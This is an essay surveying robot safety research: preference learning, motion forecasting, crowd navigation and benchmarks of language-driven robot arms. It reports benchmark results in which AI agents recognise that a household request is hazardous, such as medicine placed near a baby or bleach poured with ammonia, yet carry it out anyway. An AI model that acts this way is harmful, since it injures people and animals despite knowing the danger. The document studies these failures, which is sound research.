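People working with a robot are usually busy with their own tasks and don't want to stop to teach it. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use people's work on those tasks as evidence of their preferences. In their experiment, a robot arm passed ingredients to a person making pizza. The person could press a button to approve or reject the robot's actions, but the robot also learned from each action the person took with the ingredients, assuming they preferred it to the available alternatives. For example, if a cook keeps putting containers back before taking new ones, the robot may infer that they want an uncluttered table and bring one ingredient at a time.

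This works only if the same weights apply to both partners:

preference score = w · φ(robot's action) + w · φ(person's action)

In simulation, the average error in the weights was 0.15 when learning from both actions and buttons, compared with 0.24 for actions alone and 0.25 for buttons alone. With 21 real people, who made three pizzas each, the errors were much larger, at 0.849 for both, 0.911 for actions alone and 1.005 for buttons alone. The overall difference was not statistically significant (F(2,40) = 2.77, p = 0.07). Candon and colleagues also calculated how often a robot using the learned weights would act against the person's preferences. This rate was slightly lower with actions alone (33.3 per cent) than with actions and buttons together (36.4 per cent).

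The preferences in this experiment were about the order of ingredients and how many could be on the table at once. It is reasonable to assume that people want the robot to handle these things as they do themselves, but that assumption is often wrong for distance, speed and force. A cook may chop quickly with the blade a centimetre from their own fingers, because they can feel where their hand is and stop at once, but would be horrified if the robot chopped that close to them. A robot that learned about clearance from the way people handle their own knives could infer that they hardly value it.

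### Whether robots need to see bad behaviour

Demonstrations also leave out whatever the teacher would never do. If the robot passes the colleague at 0.6 metres or more in every demonstration, it learns that 0.6 metres is good, but it has to guess whether 0.4 would be tolerable or alarming unless it is also given a rejected example at that distance.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that this gap is serious in the newer reward models, which are neural networks that score a video of a robot against a written instruction. Developers use these scores to train robots further and to choose between possible movements. Tian and colleagues took videos of real robots that people had already rated, and checked how often three leading reward models ranked two attempts the same way those people had. The rankings matched 72 to 77 per cent of the time for picking up and placing objects, but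 only 52 to 62 per cent of the time for using tools, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The models tended to reward anything that looked like progress. In one video, a robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models still scored it highly. The researchers blame the training data, which is mostly successes because developers usually throw failures away.

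The researchers then gave one of the models examples of failure. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks, and adding scores that showed when each attempt went wrong improved it by about 10 per cent on pouring and tool use. The researchers took the examples from the same tasks they used for testing, so the gain might be smaller on a task for which nobody has recorded a failure.

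Tian and colleagues consider several alternatives. Web videos include plenty of accidents, but models trained on them evidently don't apply that knowledge reliably to robots. Better sensors would help, yet people could judge these videos without any sense of touch. A more serious suggestion is to have the model report its uncertainty and act cautiously when it is unsure. They reply that nobody can check such a model with successes alone, because measuring how often it approves behaviour that people would reject requires examples of behaviour that people have rejected. This seems right, and it applies equally to a robot with five named features and a weight for each.

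Tian and colleagues' case for using examples of bad behaviour is weaker where engineers can write down a rule, such as not pointing a knife at people. The researchers accept that explicit rules could complement learned rewards. Examples are more useful for faults that are hard to specify in advance, such as a grip that looks firm but lets a bowl of soup slip. The evidence so far comes mainly from robots handling objects on tables, not from robots passing people, touching them or handing them things. It shows that reward models fail to detect careless work, and it is plausible, but not established, that they also fail to detect danger to a bystander.

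### Collecting bad examples without hurting anyone

Letting a robot misbehave beside people is a poor way to learn what they object to, but software that blocks every dangerous movement also blocks the examples the robot most needs. *Asking Smarter Questions* addressed this problem in its own study by showing participants simulated clips instead of a moving arm.

Developers can start with failures that have already happened. Tian and colleagues mainly ask companies and laboratories to stop discarding records of failures in testing and everyday use, and to share them in a common format with privacy protections. Using these records adds no danger, but serious failures near people are rare, and companies have reasons not to publish them.

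Developers can also make examples of failure from recordings of success. *RoboReward* (2026) describes pairing a video of a successful task with an instruction the robot didn't follow, or cutting the video off before the robot finishes. This is cheap and completely safe. However, cutting short a video of a robot carefully carrying coffee produces an example of an unfinished delivery, not of a robot nearly hitting someone in the face.

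Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four ways of getting more realistic failures:

| Source of the failures | Does the real arm have to fail? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A person guides the arm through a mistake, and the arm replays it | Yes | Slowest to collect |
| The robot attempts the task with its existing software | Yes | Nobody controls what goes wrong |
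| A person acts out the mistake by hand on video | No | A hand looks different from a robot arm |
| Software scripts the mistake in a simulated copy of the scene | No | The images look less real |

They adjusted a reward model with each set, then used it to train a real arm to remove a lid, pour from a cup and stack cups. The arm succeeded in 40 per cent of trials on average with the unadjusted reward model, and in 60 to 73.3 per cent with the adjusted ones. Guided mistakes gave the best result, but acted and simulated ones were competitive. In cup stacking, training with the unadjusted model made the arm worse. Its success rate fell from 45 per cent to 5 per cent after training with that model, which treated cups that were already stacked as a sign of progress.

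This is encouraging for robots that work near people, because two of the sources don't require the arm to move dangerously. Someone could act out a careless pass with an empty mug and a mannequin, or a simulation could send a knife past a virtual person. But Thiruvenkadam and colleagues tested only whether the robot completed its task, with no hazards to people present, and they measured each task's success rate over just 20 trials. They also found that a reward model's score on recorded videos only loosely predicted how well the arm would perform after training, so developers would still need to test the resulting behaviour physically, at first with nobody in reach.

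Someone also has to judge the examples, and a person who accepts a robot arm passing 30 centimetres away in a video clip may flinch when it does so in their kitchen. A cautious developer could use clips to rule movements out, and let the robot come closer than its default distance only after the person has sat beside the real arm and accepted that distance while it moved slowly with an empty cup.

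## When the robot mispredicts where a person will move

Even a robot with an accurate estimate of how much room a person wants has to predict where that person will be when it arrives. Many robots do this by inferring where the person is heading, assuming a fairly direct route, and calculating how likely the person is to be in each part of the room at each moment over the next few seconds. The planner then treats a place as free if that probability is low enough. If the inferred destination or route is wrong, the planner can send the robot across a spot just as someone steps onto it.

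Fisac and colleagues worked out how a robot can detect that such a forecast is failing. In their main example, a drone predicts the path of a person crossing a room, based on where the person is going. The drone has no information about a coffee spill on the floor, so it doesn't predict that the person will walk round the spill.

### One step to the side

The drone's model values each of the person's options by how far they would have to walk. Suppose the person can either go straight on or step to the side, which would make the walk half a metre longer. The sidestep is then worth 0.5 less, and the noisily rational model gives it this probability:

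P(sidestep) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.5β))

With β at 10, the sidestep has a probability of about 0.7 per cent. Fisac and colleagues' planner accepts a point on the drone's path if the chance of a collision there is no more than 1 per cent, so it could fly the drone through the place where the person is about to step. With β at 0.05, the probability of the sidestep is about 49 per cent, and the planner has to keep the drone away from both routes.

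The drone estimates β from the way the person walks. If it starts out treating the two values of β as equally likely and then sees one sidestep, Bayes' rule gives the low value a probability of:

0.494 / (0.494 + 0.0067) ≈ 0.99

The drone still has no information about the spill. It has only detected that its model predicts this person's movements poorly, so it spreads its forecast over more of the room and gives them more space.

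A long run of predictable behaviour makes the drone slower to lower β. After ten straight steps, the drone in this example would give the low β a probability of only 0.1 per cent. One sidestep would raise that to 8 per cent, and a second sidestep would raise it to 87 per cent. Fisac and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the probabilities drift back towards equality between measurements, so that old observations count for less. Even then, β falls only after the person has started to do something unexpected, and the drone needs to be far enough away at that point to react in time.

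### Testing the drone against real walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups. They then simulated a drone flying through the same space while each recording played back, with β fixed at 10, fixed at 0.05, or adjusted during the flight. They measured how close the drone came to the person and how long it took to reach its destination.

| What the person did | Closest distance | Flight time |
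|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to a goal the drone knew | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Walked round a spill the drone didn't know about | Greater with adjusted β | Shorter with adjusted β |
| Visited two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with adjusted β |

The spill result is good evidence that adjusting β can make a robot both safer and faster. Keeping β permanently low didn't work as well, since that drone also came closer to people than the adaptive one did. The result for the unknown goal is less encouraging, because the adaptive method saved time but kept no greater distance from people, and people in real rooms often head for places that aren't on the robot's list.

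The walks were recordings, so nobody could dodge the simulated drone or be startled by it. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration.

### What the safety certificate covers

The method produces a safety certificate, a calculated limit on the probability that the drone will hit the person. It combines a worst-case limit on how far the drone can stray from its planned path, for example because of wind, with the probability that the person will be within that distance. That probability comes entirely from the model of how people walk. If the model gives a sidestep a probability of 0.7 per cent, but almost everybody steps round a spill, a plan that meets the 1 per cent limit according to the model will put the drone in most people's way.

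A stricter limit helps only up to a point. The forecast usually gives at least a tiny probability to a large part of the room, so a drone that accepted no risk might have nowhere to fly. Fisac and colleagues leave designers or operators to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The planner also takes a shortcut. Calculating the chance of a collision over a whole flight would take too long, so it uses the chance at the riskiest single moment instead. Suppose a path has a 0.9 per cent chance of a collision at each of ten moments. The planner scores the path as 0.9 per cent and accepts it. That score is correct if the same unlikely movement by the person would cause a collision at all ten moments, but if each collision would require a different movement, the chance over the whole path is 9 per cent.

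Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut is optimistic, but argue that the drone keeps replanning and will change course as the risk rises. Their argument is reasonable when the robot can get out of the way in time. The drone in their example flies at no more than 0.25 metres per second, a quarter of the person's walking speed, so it could detect the danger and still be too slow to escape it.

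### When the person and the robot share a task

Goal inference can also stop a robot from reaching for the same object as its partner. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person and a robot setting a table together, where the robot could get in the person's way or even injure them if it fails to anticipate which object they will take.

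In an online experiment, 196 people each controlled a character on a screen and worked with virtual robots to complete sets of small tasks. One robot kept to its original plan unless that became impossible, a second replanned each time the person reached a goal, and a third predicted the goal while the person was still moving. For half the participants, the software told the third robot the goal. For the other half, the robot inferred it from the character's curved path and was wrong about 27 per cent of the time.

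Despite those errors, the robot that inferred goals finished each set 0.47 seconds faster than the one that waited, and participants preferred it. It also competed with them for the same task less often:

| Robot | How often it competed with the person for a task |
|---|---|
| Kept to its plan | 18.1% |
| Replanned after the person reached a goal | 14.6% |
| Inferred the goal during movement | 8.6% |
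| Was told the goal | 1.5% |

An imperfect guess about the person's goal was clearly better than no guess, but it led to almost six times as many conflicts as knowing the goal. Such a conflict wastes a moment on a screen, but beside a real robot arm it could put a person's hand and the gripper in the same place. We can't tell from the experiment how often that would lead to contact, partly because participants only chose the goals and the software moved their characters.

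People also change their minds halfway through a task. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2025) describes a mason who is laying bricks with a robot's help when a rainstorm forces the crew indoors to hang drywall. The site is too noisy for the mason to explain, so the robot has to notice that the mason is now reaching for screws. If it treats everything the mason has done so far as evidence of one goal, the earlier bricklaying will mislead it.

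Ghose and colleagues' robot keeps several lists of past actions that might still be relevant. When none of the lists fits any single goal, the robot infers that the person has switched goals. It then looks for a new goal that fits the latest action and as many earlier ones as possible, giving priority to actions useful for many goals. It also does broadly useful jobs itself, leaving the person with jobs that reveal more about their goal.

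They tested this on simulated cooks who switched between 30 recipes, which gave 870 combinations of first and second goal. The robot identified the new recipe sooner with their method than with an earlier one that relied on recent actions. In a single demonstration with a real robot, one of the researchers switched from a smoothie to a parfait by putting yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new method detected the change quickly, while the older one had trouble detecting it until the final step.

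However, the robot needed a complete list of possible recipes, and it took turns with the cook. It also needed two to five seconds to choose each action, long enough for someone to walk several metres. That may be fast enough to decide which ingredient to fetch, but the robot would have to predict the cook's movements much faster to keep its arm away from them.

### When the person reacts to the robot

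Fisac and colleagues assume that the person ignores the drone. This seems cautious because people who try to avoid a drone should make a collision less likely, but their reactions can also make a forecast wrong. If a robot and a pedestrian meet in a corridor and both move to the same side, the robot's movement has helped put the person in its way.

In *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023) predict the person's goal twice, first from their movement so far and then assuming the robot pursues a particular goal. In the second prediction, people tend to choose a nearby goal away from the robot's and to stick with any choice they had already made. If the person seems undecided, the robot picks a goal that should steer them towards an efficient division of the work. Otherwise, it tries not to change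 their mind.

They compared this robot with two simpler ones in a game where people moved a hand to collect diamonds on a screen. The results below are for 21 people.

| Robot | Goals reached by the team | Hesitation before moving | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always went for its nearest goal | 18.9 | 0.95 s | 19% |
| Avoided the person's predicted goal | 15.2 | 1.20 s | 33% |
| Predicted the person's reaction | 17.1 | 0.87 s | 47% |

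The simplest robot made no predictions, yet its teams scored the most. Pandya and colleagues suggest that people could easily predict what it would do and work around it. People reported changing their own goals most often with this robot, and few ranked it first, so many may have disliked working around it.

The researchers also counted 13 collisions in 37,800 time steps, which they describe as 99.96 per cent safe. Each step lasted a tenth of a second, so there was about one collision every five minutes. That rate would be alarming for a real robot arm, though people may take less care when only a character on a screen is at risk.

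People's reactions to a robot can also undermine safety margins that developers set from past errors. Conformal prediction, a common method, measures how far earlier forecasts were from what people did and makes the margin wide enough to cover, say, 95 per cent of those errors. But if the developers measured the errors among people walking without a robot, the margin may be too narrow when a robot is present. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) addresses this by simulating how people would respond to the robot's current plan, recalculating the margin, and planning again. The new margin depends on how realistic the simulated people are.

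### Whether to count on people making room

A robot that plans as if nobody will make room for it may not be able to move at all. In a busy enough space, its planner rates every path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that more precise forecasts might not solve this, because a robot could freeze even with a perfect forecast of each person's path. If a group is walking towards it shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. In practice they would probably move apart to let the robot through, but a robot that forecasts each person separately can't include that in its plan.

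Trautman's solution was to predict the movements of the people and the robot together, including how they would make room for each other. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) reports 488 runs in a university cafeteria. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. Trying to keep out of everyone's way could be dangerous, and in one run the robot hit a wall while making way for people.

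A recent experiment suggests that people don't always reciprocate. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people build block towers in a space 3.5 metres square while a robot drove between the tables they were using. They ran the study in Michigan with a 24.5-kilogram robot and in Toulouse with a 227-kilogram one. The final results cover 80 people.

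The researchers scored how much each party did to avoid a coming collision. A positive score means that party moved out of the way, and a negative score means that party made the collision more direct.

| Site | Robot's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, small robot | 0.032 | −0.041 |
| Toulouse, large robot | 0.183 | 0.024 |

At both sites, people did significantly less than the robot to avoid a collision. In Michigan, they often ignored the small robot and reached around it to place their blocks. One forecasting model, which assumed that people and the robot would cooperate equally, made predictions that were off by an average of 1.51 metres in Michigan and 0.95 metres in Toulouse. The robot's size may explain the difference, but the participants and their culture also differed.

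The cafeteria and tower-building results are compatible, because someone carrying lunch through a crowd expects to adjust to others, while someone trying to finish a task at a particular table has a reason not to. Wrongly expecting cooperation is much more dangerous than wrongly expecting none, since the robot drives towards somebody who isn't going to move rather than just wasting time. It seems sensible to let a robot approach a gap it expects people to open, provided it can still stop in time if they don't.

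### Why a smaller forecasting error may not help

Stratton and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether better forecasts lead to better robot behaviour. Researchers usually judge forecasts by average displacement error, the average distance between a person's predicted and actual positions. The study compared a robot using each of four forecasting methods with one that ignored people, all with the same planner and a top speed of 0.3 metres per second.

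Lower prediction error was associated with slightly lower team productivity at both sites (p < 0.001) and had no significant relationship with how uncomfortable people felt. Teams got more done when the robot ignored people than when it used either of the two models that accounted for people and the robot influencing each other. But people felt less discomfort when the robot used one of those models, a neural network trained on pedestrian data, than when it ignored them.

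One reason is that average error doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made. A forecast that places a person half a metre too far from the robot's path could lead to a collision, while one that places them half a metre too near has the same error but makes the robot wait. In a similar example from Stratton and colleagues, the robot drives in front of someone because the forecast underestimates their speed and there seems to be enough time. They found that forecasts with the same average error varied widely in how well they captured people's speed and direction.

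A developer who reports a lower average error hasn't shown that the robot will stay further from people. The study measured productivity, smoothness and comfort, not contacts or injuries, so it doesn't show which methods are more dangerous. But people in Toulouse felt more uncomfortable when the robot moved faster and more directly, which suggests that making a robot more efficient can make people less comfortable.

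### The cost of caution

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) followed up the drone work directly with *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. They used a graphics processor to speed up the forecasts, so that a wheeled robot could move among as many as five people at up to 1.1 metres per second. Earlier systems of this kind had moved slowly and handled no more than two people. Fast forecasts matter because a person and a robot approaching each other can get about 24 centimetres closer in a tenth of a second.

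At first the robot was too cautious, because the combined forecasts for several people filled most of the free space. The researchers fixed this by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera detected as standing still. This gave the robot more room, but the forecasts no longer allowed for someone standing still to suddenly stride off. Another weakness was that the robot kept to its previous path if the slower of the two planners couldn't find a collision-free one within a tenth of a second.

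Lu and colleagues saw some near misses, which they attribute to errors in tracking people and to differences between what the model predicted and what people did. They also noticed that people often changed course because of the robot, which the forecasts didn't account for.

Other researchers have the robot adjust its safety margin as it moves. In one real-world test in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), the robot started with a large area of uncertainty around a person and reduced it almost to nothing over about three seconds as its predictions proved accurate. This is a good way to avoid freezing, but it leaves the least protection when a previously predictable person first does something surprising.

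Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, point out that if the planner treats a wide margin as an absolute rule, it may find no permitted path. Their planner is allowed to relax the margin while it searches, so a crowded room doesn't leave the robot without a plan. Before the robot moves, the planner checks both the path and an emergency manoeuvre against the full margin.

Excessive caution still causes problems for robots in ordinary rooms. *CoopUQ* (2026) describes 48 trials in four everyday settings with one to three pedestrians. Robots ran out of time mostly because they slowed down or went back and forth among furniture and people. When pedestrians surrounded a robot, it sometimes hit a wall, much as Trautman's robot had in the cafeteria.

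Robots can avoid some of these situations by staying out of crowds. In *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments*, Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues (2026) use learned patterns of how people move through a building to choose the order in which a robot visits places. They tested this on data from a shopping mall and in a simulated museum. A delivery robot could likewise put off entering a busy corridor, but this doesn't help when the delivery is urgent or there is only one corridor.

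### Robots among the public

Tests in public places are encouraging but small. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a robot crossed part of a science museum 20 times during a holiday, often with about ten people around it, and the researchers saw no collisions or freezing. For safety, the robot moved by itself only while a supervisor held its handle, and the supervisor's presence may have affected how visitors behaved. Twenty crossings are too few to establish a low accident rate. A robot with a 10 per cent chance of hitting someone on each crossing would complete all 20 without a collision about 12 per cent of the time.

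*Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) shows one collision-free run at an indoor exhibition and says larger field studies are still needed. Success in one crowd may not carry over to a denser one, and *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations don't test crowds denser than those the developers had worked with.

Delivery robots already operate among people who haven't been briefed and may not be watching them. According to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), a parking attendant alleges that in 2023, when she was 73, a Starship robot crossed in front of her, then reversed into her as she walked behind it and knocked her down. According to the lawsuit, she suffered a spinal fracture. Police recorded a cut on her arm and reported that the robot drove away and then reversed a second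 time. The article doesn't establish whether the software mispredicted her path, failed to detect her, or made no prediction.

A robot can also cause injuries without touching anyone. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) describes a delivery robot that entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply to avoid it, and standing passengers fell. Nothing suggests that the robot had misjudged where a pedestrian would walk. But a forecast covering only the people near the robot would have missed this danger, because the injured people were inside the bus.

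## Household robots that act on spoken or written requests

When someone tells a household robot to close the microwave, they state one preference, that the door end up shut, and leave many others unstated. For example, they don't want the door to trap a child's fingers or hit a cat sitting in front of it. People don't mention such things because another person would take them for granted and because nobody could list them all. The robot has to infer these preferences, and if it gets them wrong, it can follow the instruction exactly and still do something the person would never have agreed to.

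### How words become movements

A vision-language agent is a general-purpose model that takes in images and text and controls a robot by calling movement tools. It receives the request and camera images, then replies with commands such as "pick up the object at this point in the image" or "move the gripper 10 centimetres to the left". Ordinary control software carries these out, and the model receives new images before choosing its next commands. It can also refuse a request.

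A vision-language-action model produces the movements itself. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe the usual training. Developers start with a model that has already learned from text and images on the web, then train it to copy demonstrations by minimising:

loss = −Σ log P(demonstrated action | images, instruction)

The sum runs over the steps of the demonstrations, and the loss falls as the model assigns more probability to what the demonstrator did. The formula has no term for harm or for anything the person would object to. The demonstrations also show only tasks that somebody wanted done, so they include no refusals.

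These models can rely more on the picture than on the words. *LangForce* (2026) compared a standard model with one that received images but no instructions. In three sets of simulated tasks where each scene went with only one task, the image-only model succeeded 86 to 99.6 per cent of the time, close to the standard model's rate. In a fourth set, where the same scene could go with several tasks, it succeeded 9.8 per cent of the time, compared with 97.4 per cent for the standard model. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that π0.5, a widely used model of this kind, still completed 31.6 per cent of one set of tasks without a meaningful instruction. A robot like this could misunderstand a request because the kitchen looks like one where its demonstrators did something else.

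### Which failures are misread preferences

If the robot closes the door on the cat, or does something else the person didn't want, the fault could lie in three places:

| Failure | Example | Is it a misread preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the request | The robot closes the fridge, where a child has a hand in the door | Yes, it misread the stated preference |
| Missing the hazard | The robot doesn't detect the cat | No, if it would have stopped for a cat it had detected |
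| Recognising the hazard but acting anyway | The robot detects the cat and closes the door | Only if it has concluded that the person would want the door closed regardless |

When a robot closes a door on a cat, one way to tell whether it missed the hazard or misread a preference is to ask what information would have prevented the accident. If being told "there's a cat in front of the door" would have stopped the robot, it had missed the hazard. If it also needed to be told "I'd rather leave the door open than hurt the cat", it had misread a preference. If neither sentence would have helped, the robot had the information and didn't use it, which is closer to disobedience. The distinction is hard to apply to large models because they have no separate weight on the cat's safety for engineers to inspect.

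A household robot can be dangerous even when it understands a request correctly. If somebody tells it to put a knife on a baby and it does so, its fault is obeying the request.

### Ninety-one hazardous scenes

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how robots respond when carrying out a request would cause harm. Their benchmark, LBJ-Bench, puts a simulated robot arm at a kitchen table in 91 hazardous scenes and 12 safe ones. They took the hazards from housing and child-safety standards and from surveys about home insurance, keeping only those that a tabletop arm could cause and the simulator could show. The scenes cover fire, burns, collisions and cuts, electricity, poisoning and damage to property. The safe scenes involve requests for the same kinds of movement with nothing at risk, such as closing a microwave with nothing in the way.

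None of the hazardous tasks could be completed safely, so the right response was to refuse. After every step, software checked whether the arm had created the dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. Three people watched 100 of the recordings, and their majority verdict matched the software's on 98.

The researchers tested twelve vision-language agents in two ways. In one test, the agent controlled the arm. In the other, it received the same image and request but only had to say whether carrying out the request would be risky. The table gives the results for seven of the agents. In hazardous episodes where the agent neither refused nor caused harm, it usually failed at the task.

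| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm | Completed safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 91.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% | 86.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% | 72.2% |
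| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 8.3% |

Ten of the twelve agents called more than 87 per cent of the hazardous requests risky, but only two refused more than 70 per cent of them when controlling a robot arm. Across all twelve, agents refused in 27.3 per cent of hazardous episodes and caused harm in 37.4 per cent. GPT-6 Astra answered that closing the microwave near the cat was risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat but hit the cat while closing the door.

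The gap may be a little smaller than it looks. The researchers asked the yes-or-no question only about hazardous requests, so an agent that called everything risky would have scored 100 per cent. The question also draws attention to danger, while the instructions for controlling the arm didn't mention safety. But people don't normally ask a robot whether a request is risky before making it, so the behaviour with the arm is the better guide to what would happen in a kitchen.

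Agents caused harm most often when only the image showed the danger. In 34 such scenes, the request was an ordinary one such as "turn on the stove", and agents caused harm in 49.7 per cent of episodes. These ordinary requests are the best test of unstated preferences. The rate was 34.4 per cent in another 30 scenes, where the request named a combination that might be dangerous, such as putting a frying pan on a baby when the pan has just come off the burner. It was 25.2 per cent in the remaining 27, where the words alone made the harm clear.

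The agents also did badly when the harm would come later. The poisoning scenes asked the arm to put medicine or a cleaning product beside food, or within reach of a baby or kitten. Agents refused only 6.7 per cent of the time and caused harm in 61.1 per cent of episodes. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 94.7 per cent of its poisoning episodes, although it never did in the scenes about burning a person or an animal. The 25 poisoning scenes account for about 45 per cent of all harmful episodes, but some of the harm they count might never happen, since a parent might move a closed bottle away from a baby in time. Without these scenes, the overall harm rate falls from 37.4 to about 28 per cent, which is still high.

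### Why the agents went ahead

The agents wrote a short note after each set of actions. Chang and colleagues used these notes to sort the 1,224 harmful episodes:

| What the agent wrote | Share of harmful episodes |
|---|---|
| Never mentioned the victim, or the source of the hazard as a danger | 48.7% |
| Mentioned one of them correctly but not that the action was dangerous | 26.2% |
| Mentioned a danger and went ahead | 16.3% |
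| Misidentified the victim or the source, for example by calling a lit stove off | 8.7% |

In most of these cases, the agents seem to have missed the hazard rather than misread what people wanted. But that conclusion depends on notes the agents wrote after each decision, and they could have left out something that affected their choice.

Claude Fable 5.2 was unusual in that it refused more often than most, yet its notes mentioned a danger in 67.6 per cent of the episodes where it did cause harm. In one, it put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby". It avoided bumping the baby but left the medicine within reach, which was the danger. The agent seems to have understood that nobody wanted the baby hurt but to have misjudged how that could happen.

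Asking agents to reason before acting didn't help: harm was 41 per cent with written reasoning and 39.5 per cent without it. Reminding them that the people, babies and animals in the images were living beings cut harm from 37.4 to 30.4 per cent. The reminder contained no information about what the person wanted, which again suggests that much of the harm came from overlooking the victim.

A robot may still follow a dangerous request when it knows what the objects are. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models five dangerous tasks, such as "put the can on the burner" when the can held compressed air. The models refused 73 per cent of the time when a user asked for written instructions, but 19 per cent when they controlled a simulated arm and 18 per cent when they were also given a list of the objects. When the task was to pour bleach and ammonia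 into one cup on a real robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 trials and attempted the pour in 18 of those 21. Models went along with the burner request in 174 trials on a real robot and did not mention pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although the same models raised these dangers when asked in text.

GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request for written help but never refused when it controlled the real robot arm. The text and robot tests don't ask for quite the same thing, and one of the five tasks, stabbing a doll, harms nobody. Sun and colleagues also used only one wording for each task, but the difference is too large for wording to explain. Developers can't assume that a model that gives sensible safety advice will follow it when it controls a robot arm.

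### Robots that looked safe because they failed

Chang and colleagues ran eight vision-language-action models through the same scenes. These models can't refuse in words, so the researchers counted staying still as a refusal. Only one model ever stayed still, in 4.4 per cent of hazardous episodes, and it completed none of the safe tasks. That model and two others had harm rates below 3 per cent, far lower than GPT-6 Astra's.

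The models got those rates because they failed at the tasks. The released models had learned at most 40 short tasks with a vocabulary of about 70 words, and most of the objects on the table were new to them. To check this explanation, the researchers trained three of the models further on 540 demonstrations of the same kinds of movement in scenes without hazards. Babies, hands and pets appeared in these demonstrations, but only with harmless objects.

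| Model | Safe tasks completed, before and after | Harm in hazardous scenes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0%, 16.7% | 1.1%, 11.0% |
| π0 | 0%, 33.3% | 2.0%, 13.8% |
| π0.5 | 19.4%, 38.9% | 19.0%, 34.6% |

All three became more useful and more dangerous. A low accident rate is therefore weak evidence that a robot is safe unless there is also evidence that the robot can do the task.

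Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) controlled for skill more directly in *HazardArena* by pairing safe and dangerous scenes. In one pair, the robot hands a baby either a toy or a knife, so the movement is almost the same and only the meaning differs. They trained four models on the safe versions alone, then tested them on both versions. As training went on, the models got better at the safe tasks and at the matching dangerous ones. By the end, π0 completed 36 per cent of the safe tasks and 33 per cent of the dangerous ones.

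The 33 per cent figure understates the danger because it excludes near misses, such as when a robot drops the knife just before the baby gets it. The researchers therefore also recorded how often harm became imminent, which happened in 61 per cent of π0's dangerous trials. Counting only completed accidents can also make a more dangerous model look safer. In the task of pushing an object into a power socket, one model finished slightly less often than another (34 per cent compared with 36) but reached the point of imminent harm more often (62 per cent compared with 46).

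They repeated the test with π0 on a real arm, using a soft mannequin as the baby and harmless substitutes for the hazards. π0 completed 46 per cent of the safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. When the task was to hand something to the baby, it completed 89 per cent of the safe tasks and 82 per cent of the dangerous ones.

Chen and colleagues tested a promising remedy, adding an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot received a dangerous instruction, approached the objects and then withdrew. After this training, the real arm completed 0.4 per cent of the dangerous tasks and 47.4 per cent of the safe ones. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs that looked or sounded alike.

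Chang and colleagues point out that HazardArena's instructions name the hazard, so a robot can learn to withdraw when it receives words such as "knife" and "baby" together. But an instruction such as "Close the microwave" is worded the same whether or not a cat is in the way. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of training works when the only warning is in the camera image.

### Written rules for robots

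Developers can give the robot rules in ordinary language instead of training it on refusals. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) worked on this approach in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They use "semantic safety" to mean the many common-sense limits that depend on what things are, such as not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. A robot constitution is a list of such rules that developers put before every request to the model.

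The researchers had models write the rules, starting from ordinary photographs of homes and offices. One model suggested a dangerous change to each scene, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. The researchers used another step to find situations where a rule would give the wrong answer and to amend that rule. Amending one set of rules, or constitution, raised its agreement with people's judgments from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The best constitution reached 84.3 per cent.

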